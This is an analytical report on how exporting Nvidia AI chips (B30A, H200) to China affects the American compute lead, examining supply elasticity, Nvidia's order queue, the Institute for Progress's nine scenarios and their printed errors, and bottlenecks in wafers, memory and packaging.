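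This argument has some merit over a few months, since finished stacks of older memory can't be used in a Vera Rubin. It is much less convincing over a longer period. IFP cites TSMC as saying that the older and newer processes share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and TSMC regularly moves capacity from older processes to newer ones. The commentary also leaves out Blackwell chips, some of which use the same memory stacks as the H200. Its statement that Nvidia is prioritising capacity for newer chips is hard to reconcile with its claim that there is no practical way to shift production between the two types. Treating chips as a single good is too simple, but in 2026 it seems closer to the truth than treating them as two independent markets.

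### Nvidia's market power and its waiting list

The supply curve in the model describes an industry of many small producers that each take the price as given, whereas Nvidia sets its own prices. Weyl and Fabinger's *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* extends the standard principles of tax incidence to firms with market power, so the theory still applies, but the formulas are more complicated.

The two extremes still hold in a simple case where Nvidia can charge different prices in China and elsewhere, and each chip costs the same to make until capacity runs out. If Nvidia has spare capacity, gaining Chinese customers gives it no reason to change its price for anyone else, so the displacement rate is 0. At full capacity, any chip for China has to come from another customer, so the rate is 1. The values in between are less reliable because a monopolist has no supply curve from which to calculate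 ε.

A bigger problem for the model is that Nvidia apparently doesn't let the price rise in a shortage. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in February 2024, "We allocate fairly" (Robison, 2024). In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he denied that the highest bidder gets the chips (Liang, *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*). According to a summary on SemiWiki, Nvidia looks at customers' forecasts and purchase orders, checks whether their data centres are ready, and then serves them in the order in which they ordered. In *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*, South (2026) describes this as giving up short-term pricing power to serve long-term customers, who need predictable costs to plan data centres worth billions. This is Huang's own account, and nobody outside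 Nvidia can check it against the order book.

If it is right, one buyer's purchases displace other buyers' by delaying them. Suppose Nvidia ships 100 chips a month and has orders for 600. In January, a Chinese company orders 100 more, which ship in July. Customers already in the queue are unaffected, but everyone who orders later waits an extra month. Nobody pays more or cancels. From the end of July until Nvidia clears the queue, these later customers together have 100 fewer chips than they would have had without the Chinese order.

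The displacement rate is 0 when measured at the end of June and 1 at the end of the year, if there is still a queue. If Nvidia has cleared the queue by the following summer, the rate returns to 0, though American companies have lost months of use of the chips. None of this could be detected from a price, but it could be detected under the January rule's delay condition, at least in principle, because that condition covers new orders as well as existing ones.

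A queue also changes who loses. When the price rises, the buyers who value chips least drop out, but in a queue the losers are those who ordered late or whose buildings aren't finished. An American company without power for its data centre may lose little if its chips go to China first. CNAS thinks power was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, and that chips became the tighter constraint in 2026, so a delay now hurts American buyers more than it would have two years ago.

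When the price is fixed, even a levy can have a very different effect from the one in the wedge formula. If Nvidia charged everyone the same, a Chinese sale would bring in 25 percent less than a sale to the next American in the queue. CSIS points out that this gives Nvidia a reason to put American sales first. If Nvidia acted on that reason alone, it would sell nothing to China while the queue lasted, whereas under the wedge formula Chinese sales would fall only partly. Nvidia also has reasons to want a foothold in China, so its actual response is probably somewhere in between.

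Prices do rise elsewhere in the supply chain. The median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, according to IFP, even though chips of that age normally get cheaper. Some prices for DRAM, the ordinary memory also used to build HBM, rose more than 600 percent in 2025, according to CNAS. Some of TSMC's customers reportedly offered double the usual price for capacity. A buyer waiting for chips from Nvidia can rent instead, at a price that reflects the shortage, so some of the buyers displaced are cloud customers who never dealt with Nvidia.

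Even so, a higher bid doesn't always secure capacity further up the supply chain. CNAS notes that long contracts commit much of the capacity for processors and memory, leaving additional capacity "unavailable at any price", and that TSMC reserves some for reliable customers such as Apple even when they pay less. Where manufacturers ration like this, the displacement rate can be close to 1 whatever η is, because no price rise leads anyone to buy less or produce more.

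### Capacity that chipmakers build for expected customers

Manufacturers can still decide to expand because of a long queue or the prospect of Chinese customers. Bloomfield and Gordon accept that losing the Chinese market may not change output in the short run, when factories are full. They argue that the loss matters for long-term planning, because companies with a larger market invest more in research and production. The economic evidence they cite is mainly about invention, so it supports their claim about research better than their claim about production.

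*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours minimal controls, estimates that a complete break with China would cost American chip companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year. That figure covers the whole semiconductor industry. For AI chips in 2026, the loss would be much smaller than Nvidia's Chinese sales would suggest, because customers already waiting for chips would buy most of what China didn't. The argument about investment is strongest for companies that have trouble filling their factories.

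The same order in the same year can have a different displacement rate depending on whether chipmakers expected it. Suppose chipmakers are deciding now how much to produce in 2029, and they expect other customers to want 900 chips. If they also expect China to buy 100, they build capacity for 1,000, and the others still get 900 after China buys its 100. If they expect a ban, they build capacity for only 900. If Washington then unexpectedly allows the sale, the others get 800.

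In the first case, the sale's effect on other buyers also depends on what it is compared with. If Washington had announced a lasting ban years earlier, chipmakers would have built capacity for only 900 chips. The other buyers would then have had 900, the same number they have with the sale. But a surprise ban in 2029 would have left them with all 1,000, so compared with that, the sale leaves them with 100 fewer chips. An official reviewing a licence application makes the second comparison because the factories already exist, but a legislator deciding policy for the next decade should make the first.

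It is unclear how much capacity chipmakers would add for China. CNAS estimates that a new TSMC plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and says chipmakers remember being stuck with excess capacity after the pandemic. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and he was talking about demand in general, not demand from China in particular.

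Chinese demand for American chips is much less certain, because each sale needs permission from two governments, and both have changed their policies in the past year. Chipmakers would probably build less capacity for it than for American orders of the same size. If Washington allowed Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, a plant that TSMC started today might just be ready in time. But TSMC would have to commit the money now, before knowing what either government will decide.

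## Nine scenarios for selling Blackwell chips to China

In October 2025, while the Trump administration was deciding whether to let Nvidia sell the B30A to China, the Institute for Progress published the best-known estimates of how chip sales would affect the American lead in compute. For each of nine scenarios for 2026, it assumed how many chips China would get and whether other buyers would get fewer as a result, without modeling supply and demand, and then calculated the compute advantage. The results range from a 31-fold American advantage to a small Chinese one.

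### One formula for all nine results

IFP described its calculation in words, but one formula reproduces every result:

compute advantage = 0.75 × (Q − λX) / (D + X)

- Q is the planned production of American-designed chips, 6.89 million B300-equivalents.
- D is China's own production, 0.167 million.
- X is the number of American-designed chips that go to China, whether legally or through smuggling.
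- λ is the displacement rate, 0 if supply is elastic and 1 if it is inelastic.

The 0.75 comes from IFP's assumption that American buyers get three quarters of the chips that don't go to China, and buyers in partner countries get the rest.

The figure for planned production is an extrapolation. IFP estimated that the world had 1.02 million B300-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2024 and 3.34 million a year later. It assumed that this stock would grow 2.3-fold in 2026, to 7.68 million, which requires 4.34 million new B300-equivalents. Dividing that number by Nvidia's 63 percent share of TSMC's advanced packaging gives 6.89 million for all American designers.

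The three export scenarios differ in how much China buys. In the conservative scenario, it buys 26 percent of Nvidia's planned production, the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. In the baseline scenario, it buys 45 percent. IFP's precedent is 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling chipmaking equipment and several American and allied suppliers earned well over 40 percent of their revenue in China. The aggressive scenario extends the 45 percent share to every American chip designer, including Google and Amazon. Those two companies would have to start selling their chips or build large data centres in China.

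If exports are banned, China either gets nothing or smuggles 4 percent of planned production, a share IFP carried over from an estimate for 2024. IFP assumed that China would have no reason to smuggle once it could buy the B30A legally.

| Scenario | Chips going to China (millions of B300-equivalents) | New American chips if supply is elastic | Advantage | New American chips if supply is inelastic | Advantage |
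|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, no smuggling | 0 | 5.17 | 31x | 5.17 | 31x |
| Ban, 4% smuggled | 0.28 | 5.17 | 11.7x | 4.96 | 11.2x |
| Conservative exports | 1.13 | 5.17 | 4.0x | 4.32 | 3.3x |
| Baseline exports | 1.95 | 5.17 | 2.4x | 3.70 | 1.7x |
| Aggressive exports | 3.10 | 5.17 | 1.6x | 2.84 | China leads by 1.1x |

There are nine results because supply elasticity makes no difference when China gets no American chips.

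In the baseline scenario, China buys 45 percent of 4.34 million B300-equivalents, which is 1.95 million, or about 3.9 million B30As. Its own production brings its total to 2.12 million. If supply is elastic, chipmakers produce 8.84 million B300-equivalents instead of 6.89 million, and American buyers still get 5.17 million, a 2.4x advantage over China. If supply is inelastic, only 4.94 million are left for everyone outside China. American buyers get 3.70 million of these, 1.46 million fewer than without the sales to China, and partners get 1.23 million, 0.49 million fewer. The American advantage is then 1.7x.

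IFP calculated only the two extremes of the displacement rate. At a rate of 0.5, chipmakers produce half of China's chips as extra output, and American buyers get 4.44 million. The American advantage is then about 2.1x.

A displacement rate of 1 makes physical sense for the B30A if output is fixed. The chip was to have one processor die and four memory stacks, half as many of each as the B300, so two B30As would use the main parts of one B300 and deliver the same performance. IFP's inelastic cases also cover Chinese customers who stop renting from American cloud companies and buy their own chips.

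### Chinese purchases are an assumption

IFP's baseline scenario assumes that China gets 1.95 million B300-equivalents whether supply is elastic or inelastic. Because that number is an input, the model can't show whether supply elasticity affects how many chips China gets. It shows only how elasticity affects the number of chips other buyers lose and China's share of Nvidia's sales, which is 31 percent if supply is elastic and 45 percent if it isn't.

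The supply assumption matters little in rows of the table where China gets a small share of planned production. If s is that share, the inelastic result is always the elastic result multiplied by 1 − s. Inelastic supply therefore lowers the advantage by 4 percent in the smuggling scenario, 16 percent in the conservative one, 28 percent in the baseline and 45 percent in the aggressive one. Most of the fall comes from the chips China gains, since going from smuggling alone to baseline exports lowers the advantage by 79 percent even with elastic supply. The chips Americans lose under inelastic supply lower it further.

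The order of the results can reverse if the comparison holds China's share of sales constant instead of the number of chips it buys. The 26 percent in the conservative scenario was a share of Nvidia's actual revenue, but IFP applied it to planned production. If chipmakers expand output to serve China, the same 1.13 million B300-equivalents make up only 21 percent of the larger total. China would have to buy 1.52 million to reach 26 percent of sales under elastic supply, and the American advantage would then be 3.1x, lower than the 3.3x under inelastic supply. Neither comparison is wrong, but the gap between 4.0x and 3.3x represents the effect of supply elasticity only when the number of chips sold to China is held constant.

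The forecasts of production matter much less than they seem to. Doubling China's own output would cut the 31x advantage in half, but the baseline result with elastic supply would fall only from 2.4x to 2.3x, because nearly all of China's new chips in that scenario are American. A larger forecast for American output would also change the export results very little, since Chinese purchases are a percentage of it and would grow too. This is fortunate, because IFP's forecast may have been low. It has Nvidia's output growing 88 percent in 2026, while Nvidia reported that data centre revenue in its third fiscal quarter, which ended in October, was up 110 percent on a year earlier. (Higher prices could account for some of that.)

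### Mistakes in the printed scenarios

The nine printed advantages are all correct given IFP's assumptions, but several of the percentages around them are not.

The most serious error is in the aggressive scenario with elastic supply. In the text, the American industry sells China 31 percent of planned production, which would give an advantage of 2.2x, but the printed result of 1.6x requires 45 percent, the same as in the inelastic version. The 31 percent is China's share of actual sales after production expands (0.45 divided by 1.45), and IFP printed it in both places.

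The elastic versions of the conservative and baseline scenarios give China's share of Nvidia's revenue as 22 and 35 percent. The correct figures are about 21 and 31 percent. IFP seems to have taken China's share of industry sales, 14 and 22 percent, and divided it by Nvidia's 63 percent share of planned production. But Nvidia makes all the extra chips in these scenarios, so its share of the industry rises to 68 percent in the conservative scenario and 71 percent in the baseline.

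The mistake in the eight-chip footnote doesn't affect the scenarios, which use the three-to-one split correctly. The PDF edition from the Institute for Progress also contains all these slips.

None of this changes the headline results, but a reader who tried to rebuild the aggressive scenario using the 31 percent as stated would get a different answer and might well conclude that the model was broken.

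### Who loses the chips?

IFP assumed that American and partner buyers lose chips in proportion to what they would have bought, so Americans bear 75 percent of any loss. IFP gave no evidence for this assumption, and the results are quite sensitive to it.

In the baseline scenario with inelastic supply, the U.S. advantage is 1.5x if Americans bear the whole loss, 1.7x if they bear three quarters and 2.0x if they bear half. In the aggressive scenario, China overtakes the United States only if Americans bear more than about 61 percent of the loss. If they bear half, the United States keeps a 1.1x lead. The model's most quoted result, that China could overtake the United States, therefore depends on fixed output, very large sales by companies that don't normally sell chips, and American buyers being no better than others at keeping their orders.

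Americans might lose less than their share of the missing chips. The largest American cloud companies order early and in bulk, which helps when Nvidia fills orders in the sequence it receives them. An exporter trying to comply with the January 2026 rule would also delay a customer in France or Japan before one in Texas. But Americans might lose more than their share if the missing chips were ones ordered mostly by Americans, such as the newest Blackwells.

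Shifting the loss to partners improves the American ratio without adding any chips. A policymaker who cares about the combined computing power of the United States and its partners should look at their combined advantage over China. In the baseline scenario, that advantage is 3.3x with elastic supply and 2.3x with inelastic supply, however they divide the loss.

### What happens if the price can rise

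The model has no prices. That wouldn't matter under a binding licence limit, but the export scenarios have no such limit. In them, China buys as much as IFP thinks it would want, but buyers can't all get what they want in a shortage.

Suppose at today's price China wants 1.95 million B300-equivalents and everyone else wants the 6.89 million that chipmakers planned to produce. Total demand is then 8.84 million chips. If output is fixed at 6.89 million, the price rises until demand falls to match. If Chinese and other buyers are equally sensitive to price, each group gets 78 percent of what it wanted. China gets 1.52 million, American buyers get 4.03 million, and the advantage is 2.4x, the same as with elastic supply.

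| Scenario | Elastic supply | Fixed output, Chinese purchases unchanged (IFP) | Fixed output, all buyers cut back equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative exports | 4.0x | 3.3x | 3.9x |
| Baseline exports | 2.4x | 1.7x | 2.4x |
| Aggressive exports | 1.6x | China leads by 1.1x | 1.5x |

The ratio is nearly the same with elastic and inelastic supply, because the shortage shrinks both sides by the same percentage. A small difference remains because China's own chips don't shrink in number. American companies are still much worse off than with elastic supply, with 22 percent fewer chips in the baseline scenario. The same happens if Nvidia keeps its price unchanged and fills 78 percent of every order.

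IFP could reply that its 45 percent is what China ends up with after any price rise. In that case, Chinese companies must have wanted more before the price rose, about 2.73 million B300-equivalents if all buyers cut back equally. With elastic supply they would get all of it, and the advantage would be 1.8x, compared with 1.7x with fixed output. So the large gap in the published results comes from assuming that everyone except China cuts back.

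The published inelastic results are best read as showing what happens when China's order has priority over everyone else's. That could happen. The baseline scenario has Chinese firms stockpiling aggressively, perhaps with government subsidies, and a subsidised buyer may keep buying when the price rises. Nvidia might also favour Chinese customers to keep a foothold in the market. But if Chinese buyers can turn to Huawei, they would be more sensitive to price than American buyers, and a shortage would then raise the American advantage above the figures in the last column.

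Leaving out prices also causes a smaller problem, because IFP treats a share of revenue as a share of computing power. The B30A was reportedly going to cost about $22,500, so two of them, which together match the performance of one B300, would cost about $45,000. A B300 cost around $53,000. At those prices, if China made up 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue, it would get about 29 percent of the computing power Nvidia sold.

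### The December 2025 version for the H200

On 7 December 2025, the day before Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the Institute for Progress published a second set of nine scenarios, for Hopper chips. It used the same method and American production forecast as the first set, with three changes.

IFP estimated that an H200 cluster delivers 70 percent as much training performance per dollar as a cluster of B300s, a Blackwell chip, when both use 8-bit numbers. It therefore assumed that China would spend the same amount as in the Blackwell scenarios and get 70 percent of the computing power. It also limited subsidies to $15 billion because it expected Beijing to be less generous for an older chip. In the Blackwell model, it had assumed that Nvidia and the Chinese government would together absorb the roughly 20 percent extra cost of building clusters from B30As, whatever the quantity.

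Smuggling also continues in this version, because China would still want Blackwells and could not buy them legally. The smuggled chips are therefore in addition to the H200s.

Finally, IFP calculated every result for two number formats. The B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but the H200 and Huawei's chips get no such speedup. If American companies can use 4-bit arithmetic, much of their hardware becomes three times as powerful while most of China's stays the same. IFP assumed that about 70 percent of new American computing power, consisting of all Nvidia's chips and half of Google's, could get this speedup.

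This is why the advantage without exports or smuggling, 31x in October, became a range of 21x to 49x. The October figure measured chips by total processing performance, which counts the B300's 4-bit speed. The B300 has less of an advantage in 8-bit terms, so China's own production equals 250,000 B300s instead of 167,000. Dividing 5.17 million by 250,000 gives 21. Tripling the speed of the 4-bit-capable American chips raises this to 49.

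With unrestricted H200 exports, the advantage falls to between 6.7x and 1.2x, according to the summary. The body gives a separate range for each number format, 4.0x to 1.3x for one and 6.7x to 2.1x for the other. The summary combines the two formats into one range, but its lowest result is 1.2x, while the body's is 1.3x.

The body also mislabels its first range. It attributes 4.0x to 1.3x to American companies using 4-bit arithmetic at scale, and then gives the higher range for what would happen if they were to use it. A rough recalculation settles which is which:

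| Number format | Conservative exports, elastic supply | Aggressive exports, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, recalculated | 3.9x | 1.2x |
| 8-bit, printed | 4.0x | 1.3x (body) or 1.2x (summary) |
| 4-bit, recalculated | 6.6x | 2.1x |
| 4-bit, printed | 6.7x | 2.1x |

The range from 4.0x to 1.3x must be for 8-bit arithmetic. The recalculation ignores the limit on subsidies. That limit would reduce Chinese purchases and slightly raise the American advantage, so 1.3x may be the better figure for the lowest result. The 2.1x figure is correct only if every chip that other buyers lose could have used 4-bit arithmetic. If the losses were spread evenly across all American designs, the result would be about 2.5x.

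The sentence explaining the higher range also contains an error. It compares an H200 cluster with a B300 cluster using 8-bit numbers and puts the H200's value for money at 20 percent. The 8-bit figure is 70 percent, and the 20 percent figure comes from the comparison with a B300 using 4-bit numbers. The Institute for Progress's PDF edition has the same wording.

The published ranges have caused some confusion. IFP's ratios cover only chips produced in 2026, not those installed earlier, but *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins 2025), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, cites IFP for the claim that China would buy more than two million H200s and that this would cut the American advantage in installed computing power to between 1.2x and 5x. Two million H200s is also roughly what China buys in the conservative scenario, where the 8-bit advantage is 4.0x with elastic supply.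 Reducing the advantage to 1.2x takes about 5.5 million.

### When a chip for China costs more than one chip's worth of computing

For the H200, a displacement rate of 1 may be too low. X and the losses are both measured in computing power, so if only memory limits output, λ in the formula should be 1.7, the ratio IFP calculated in March 2026 for B200s lost to H200 production.

The December scenarios seem to assume a one-for-one loss, even though IFP acknowledges in a footnote that a Blackwell wafer produces more computing power than a Hopper wafer. Using 1.7 instead of one for the H200s lowers the conservative inelastic result from 3.3x to 3.0x in 8-bit terms. In the aggressive scenario, it turns a small American lead into a Chinese lead of about 1.2x. IFP thought chip companies would be less willing to go to such extremes for the H200 than for the B30A, since they probably earn less per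 wafer on Hoppers. That makes the aggressive scenario less likely, but if it happened, the published figure would be too favourable to the United States.

The legal limit on sales also makes the larger scenarios hypothetical. IFP thinks the January rule allows at most roughly one million H200s. At that volume, the December method gives an 8-bit advantage of 5.6x with elastic supply and 4.8x with fixed output and a λ of 1.7.

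At these smaller quantities, China's own production matters again. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, puts the legal limit at 890,000 chips and estimates that exporting that many would raise China's processing power by over 250 percent relative to its projected 2026 baseline. With IFP's figure for Chinese production, the increase would be only about 140 percent. If the baseline means chips made in China that year, IAPS must expect China to make little more than half as many as IFP did. IFP also seems to have lowered its own estimate since October. In March 2026 it said that a million H200s would be about four times what China could make that year, which implies production of perhaps half its October figure or less.

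### How many chips would China buy?

Everything in the model depends on X, and there is now some evidence about its value. The conservative scenario looks like a fair estimate of what Chinese companies wanted to buy in early 2026. Its 2.3 million B30As would have cost about $51 billion at the reported price. TechInsights put unconstrained Chinese demand for the H200 at $40 billion to $50 billion, and the two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by January would have cost about $54 billion at $27,000 each. These figures are close, though they may not be independent.

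The baseline scenario is harder to defend. It would have required about $88 billion of B30A purchases in one year. Its precedent is the stockpiling of chipmaking equipment, which Beijing supported because the equipment helps China make its own chips. But imported AI chips compete with Chinese ones, and Beijing has spent much of the past year discouraging companies from buying the imports. The aggressive scenario has no precedent, and would have required about $140 billion of purchases if the chips cost the same per unit of performance.

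Actual sales have been far below even the conservative scenario. In August 2026, ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported that H200s for China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue. ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, although the US government had approved up to 100,000 for each company.

Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its latest quarter, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion, whereas China accounts for 21 to 26 percent of Nvidia's sales in the conservative scenario. If the chips were all H200s at $27,000 each, Nvidia sold about 89,000 of them, or 23,000 B300-equivalents, compared with the 282,000 B300-equivalents per quarter required in the conservative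 scenario.

Nvidia has since stopped these shipments. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned in November, told investors that the company's forecasts included no further revenue from them, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

IFP was estimating what would happen if Washington allowed B30A exports. Washington never did, so the estimate can't fairly be called a failed forecast. But IFP also expected Chinese limits on imports to be short-lived or to shrink, because Huawei couldn't make enough chips to replace the imports. In December it noted that China had not restricted the H200, and it expected Chinese companies to buy significant volumes. A month later Chinese customs was turning the chips away, so demand from Chinese companies had been a poor guide to what their government would allow.

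With sales this small, the supply assumption hardly affects the ratio. Adding 23,000 B300-equivalents to the October scenario with 4 percent smuggled lowers the advantage from 11.7x to 11.1x if supply is elastic, and from 11.2x to 10.6x if it is inelastic. The actual drop may be smaller, because a legal chip that replaces a smuggled one doesn't change X. Phillips-Robins argues that if China buys only a few hundred thousand H200s, many of them will replace chips that its companies would otherwise have smuggled or used remotely.

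## What makes chip supply elastic or inelastic

In the published scenarios, chip output is either fixed or able to grow by as much as China orders. How much it can actually grow depends on the plants that make the chips' main components and on how long those plants have to respond.

### The scarcest input limits output

Every AI chip needs three inputs that only a few companies can supply:

- advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes processors (each processor consists of one or more pieces of silicon, called dies);
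- HBM, which consists of layers of DRAM stacked and wired together;
- advanced packaging.

If chipmakers have dies for 120 chips, memory for 100 and packaging capacity for 110, they can finish 100. With 20 percent more memory, they could finish only 110, because packaging would then be the limit. In general, output is the smallest of W/w, M/m and P/p, where W, M and P are the available amounts of wafers, memory and packaging, and w, m and p are the amounts each chip needs.

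While memory is the bottleneck, chip output can rise only as fast as memory output, but chip supply can still be more elastic than memory supply. Suppose memory accounts for a tenth of a chip's price. If the chip's price rises by 5 percent and the whole increase goes to the memory makers, they earn 50 percent more per stack. If the elasticity of memory supply is only 0.1, they make 5 percent more memory. That allows 5 percent more chips to be made, so the elasticity of chip supply is 1.

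Manufacturers don't always receive the full increase when chip prices rise. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, TSMC's C. C. Wei said he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold because his customers could not survive it. He joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin (TSMC's was 67.7 percent). TSMC plans capacity mainly from demand forecasts, so one customer's high bid may have little effect on how much it builds.

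### Identical parts and shared equipment

Two chips that use different amounts of the same inputs can still compete, and IFP distinguishes two kinds of rivalry between them. Chips have unit rivalry if they need the identical part, so each part used in the first chip leaves one fewer for the second. They have capacity rivalry if their parts differ but manufacturers make those parts with largely the same equipment. IFP sets the threshold at about 70 percent shared equipment, though not strictly.

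Nvidia's A800 is an extreme example of unit rivalry. Gregory Allen's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, March 2025) explains that Nvidia made the A800 for China by blowing fuses on A100s to slow their connections. Every A800 was physically an A100 that Nvidia could no longer sell elsewhere.

The H200 competes with newer chips less directly:

| Input | H200 | B200 | Vera Rubin |
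|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | HBM3e in 8-layer stacks | The identical part | HBM4, whose layers SK Hynix and Micron make with the same process |
| Wafers | TSMC's 4-nanometre process | An improved version, made with the same core equipment | 3-nanometre process, which shares 85 to 90 percent of the tools |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-L, which shares some equipment | CoWoS-L |

The H200 and B200 can use the same memory stacks, so Nvidia can shift stacks it has already bought between the two chips without involving its suppliers. An order for H200s can therefore reduce B200 output quickly. Google's TPU v7 uses the same memory and the same type of packaging as the H200, but Nvidia doesn't control Google's supplies. Any loss of TPU output would depend on how TSMC and the memory makers divide their output among customers.

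The H200 and Vera Rubin compete only for production capacity, so a Chinese order takes longer to affect Vera Rubin output. How strongly they compete also depends on which production step is the bottleneck. SK Hynix and Micron together hold nearly 80 percent of the HBM market, but Samsung, the third supplier, uses a different DRAM process for HBM4. All three then cut vertical channels through the DRAM layers, fill them with copper and stack the layers. Much, but not all, of the equipment for these steps works for both generations of HBM.

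### How scarce the inputs were in 2026

IFP's evidence from early 2026 points to shortages of all three inputs. Wei said in November 2025 that demand for 3-nanometre wafers was about three times what TSMC could supply. Micron said in December that it could meet only half to two thirds of its customers' demand for memory. SK Hynix had essentially sold its entire 2026 output by October 2025. Samsung planned to increase its HBM capacity by nearly 50 percent during 2026, but because it had about a fifth of the market, this would add only about 10 percent to world capacity, mostly for HBM4.

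TSMC's packaging lines were sold out into 2026. Nvidia had reserved more than half of the year's expected packaging output, and TSMC reportedly could not give Google all it wanted. In March, Jensen Huang forecast at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Vera Rubin sales through 2027 and said Nvidia would still be short of chips.

TSMC's later statements give no sign that the shortage was easing. In April, Wei said that demand for CoWoS was growing by about 80 percent a year and that TSMC was racing to triple its capacity, according to t.media. In July he told investors that packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. When an analyst asked whether demand for 3-nanometre and newer wafers exceeded supply by 30 to 50 percent or by much more, Wei gave no number but called it "a very big gap". In October he said the gap was still large and that he could not tell whether it would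 widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

These statements come from companies that benefit from looking indispensable, and the size of the gap is doubtful. A threefold shortage is much larger than the 30 to 50 percent that analysts were assuming eight months later. Wei discounts what customers tell him. He said in July that he believed each of them was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several AI companies may be planning to serve the same users, in which case their combined forecasts overstate demand.

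However, a shortage much smaller than threefold could still cause displacement. If Americans would really buy even 10 percent more chips than they can get, they would probably use most of the capacity that a large H200 order would need.

### What can respond within weeks or months

Within a period of weeks, sellers can only draw on existing stock, because a wafer takes several months to pass through TSMC's plants. In late 2025, Nvidia had enough H200s in stock to fill a sudden Chinese order. But it had a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells, so a sudden order for those would have had to wait or delay other customers' orders.

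Companies can change which products they make within months, but total output is hard to change at short notice. Large customers usually discuss capacity with TSMC two to three years before production, and memory makers agree on volumes 6 to 12 months ahead. Nvidia decides much later which chips to make with the capacity it has reserved, so it could switch from H200s to Vera Rubins in March 2026.

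AI companies gain capacity overall when chipmakers divert it from other products, but not when they switch it from one AI chip to another. Nvidia reportedly cancelled its new gaming processors for 2026, and IFP expected it to cut production of some existing ones by as much as 30 to 40 percent to free memory for AI chips. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that AI would take about 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Even if TSMC made no more of these wafers in total, that shift would give AI companies 43 percent more of them, which for those companies would work like elastic supply.

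Once AI chips use 86 percent of the wafers, taking all the rest from phone makers and others would give AI chips only 16 percent more wafers. Phone makers may not lose as many wafers as AI companies gain, since phones are also moving to TSMC's newer 2-nanometre process.

### What can respond within years

Over one to two years, manufacturers can convert production lines. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production, and can also shift some work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes. The H200's 4-nanometre process belongs to the 5-nanometre family. Conversion increases the supply of Vera Rubins partly by reducing the capacity left for H200s and Blackwells, so an analyst who looked only at Vera Rubins would overestimate how elastic the overall supply of AI chips is.

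A long run of H200 orders could reduce the supply of newer chips, even without using any of their parts, because TSMC would have to keep running 4-nanometre lines that it might otherwise have converted. Packaging lines can also be converted. Huang announced in early 2025 that Nvidia would move capacity from the H200's type of packaging to the type used for Blackwells. Analysts expected the newer type to rise from 35 to 45 percent of TSMC's packaging capacity in one quarter.

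Expanding one kind of capacity can expose a shortage somewhere else. Wei said in July that some customers' products now need more testing machines, which were also in short supply. SK Hynix's HBM output may depend as much on machines for bonding the layers together as on how much DRAM it can make, and nearly all of those machines come from one supplier, Hanmi.

New factories take longer. Wei said in April that building one takes two to three years. According to 张's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a transcript of TSMC's October call, a new 3-nanometre plant in Tainan should begin production in the first half of 2027, followed by one in Arizona in the third quarter, slightly ahead of schedule. Another in Japan is due in 2028. TSMC also announced another Tainan plant, due in the first half of 2028, only about 15 to 20 months after the announcement, although planning presumably began earlier.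 SK Hynix and Micron were also building HBM plants, but as of March IFP expected no mass production from them before 2027.

The new plants are partly a response to demand. TSMC says it used to stop adding capacity for a process once it had reached its target, but it has made an exception for 3 nanometres. It also raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. Wei said the main reason was rising demand and the second was higher tool prices, so the amount of equipment TSMC buys will grow by less than the budget's increase of about 15 percent.

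A surprise order for newly made AI chips in 2026 would therefore probably have a displacement rate close to 1. An order that manufacturers have expected for three years should have a rate well below 1, but public figures don't show how far below.

### Fast growth during a shortage

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips added worldwide each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Vera Rubin sales begin to count.

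Growth this fast doesn't show that supply is elastic. Some of it comes from better designs, which get more computing power out of the same wafers and memory, and much of the rest comes from plants that TSMC and the memory makers had already decided to build. Demand also far exceeds supply, which wouldn't happen if supply were fully elastic at current prices.

Growth in output shortens the delay that displacement causes. Suppose output doubles every nine months and Chinese orders take a tenth of it from now on, with no extra production. Other buyers would then reach any given level of purchases about six weeks later (9 × log₂(1/0.9) months). If China took 28 percent, as in IFP's baseline scenario for the Blackwell chip, the delay would be about 4.3 months. The displacement rate would be 1 in both cases.

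Allen's 2025 report for CSIS makes the much stronger claim that Nvidia was "supply constrained, not demand constrained", and that since the shortage began in 2022, every chip it would have sold to China without the controls would have come at the expense of customers elsewhere, overwhelmingly in the United States. His evidence includes Larry Ellison's story of a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, to take more of their money.

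The dinner is good evidence that Nvidia had other buyers at its current price. That nearly proves Allen's point for a period of a few months. It is weaker evidence for the two and a half years he was writing about, because chipmakers expanded production a great deal in that time and might have expanded it more if they had expected to sell more in China.

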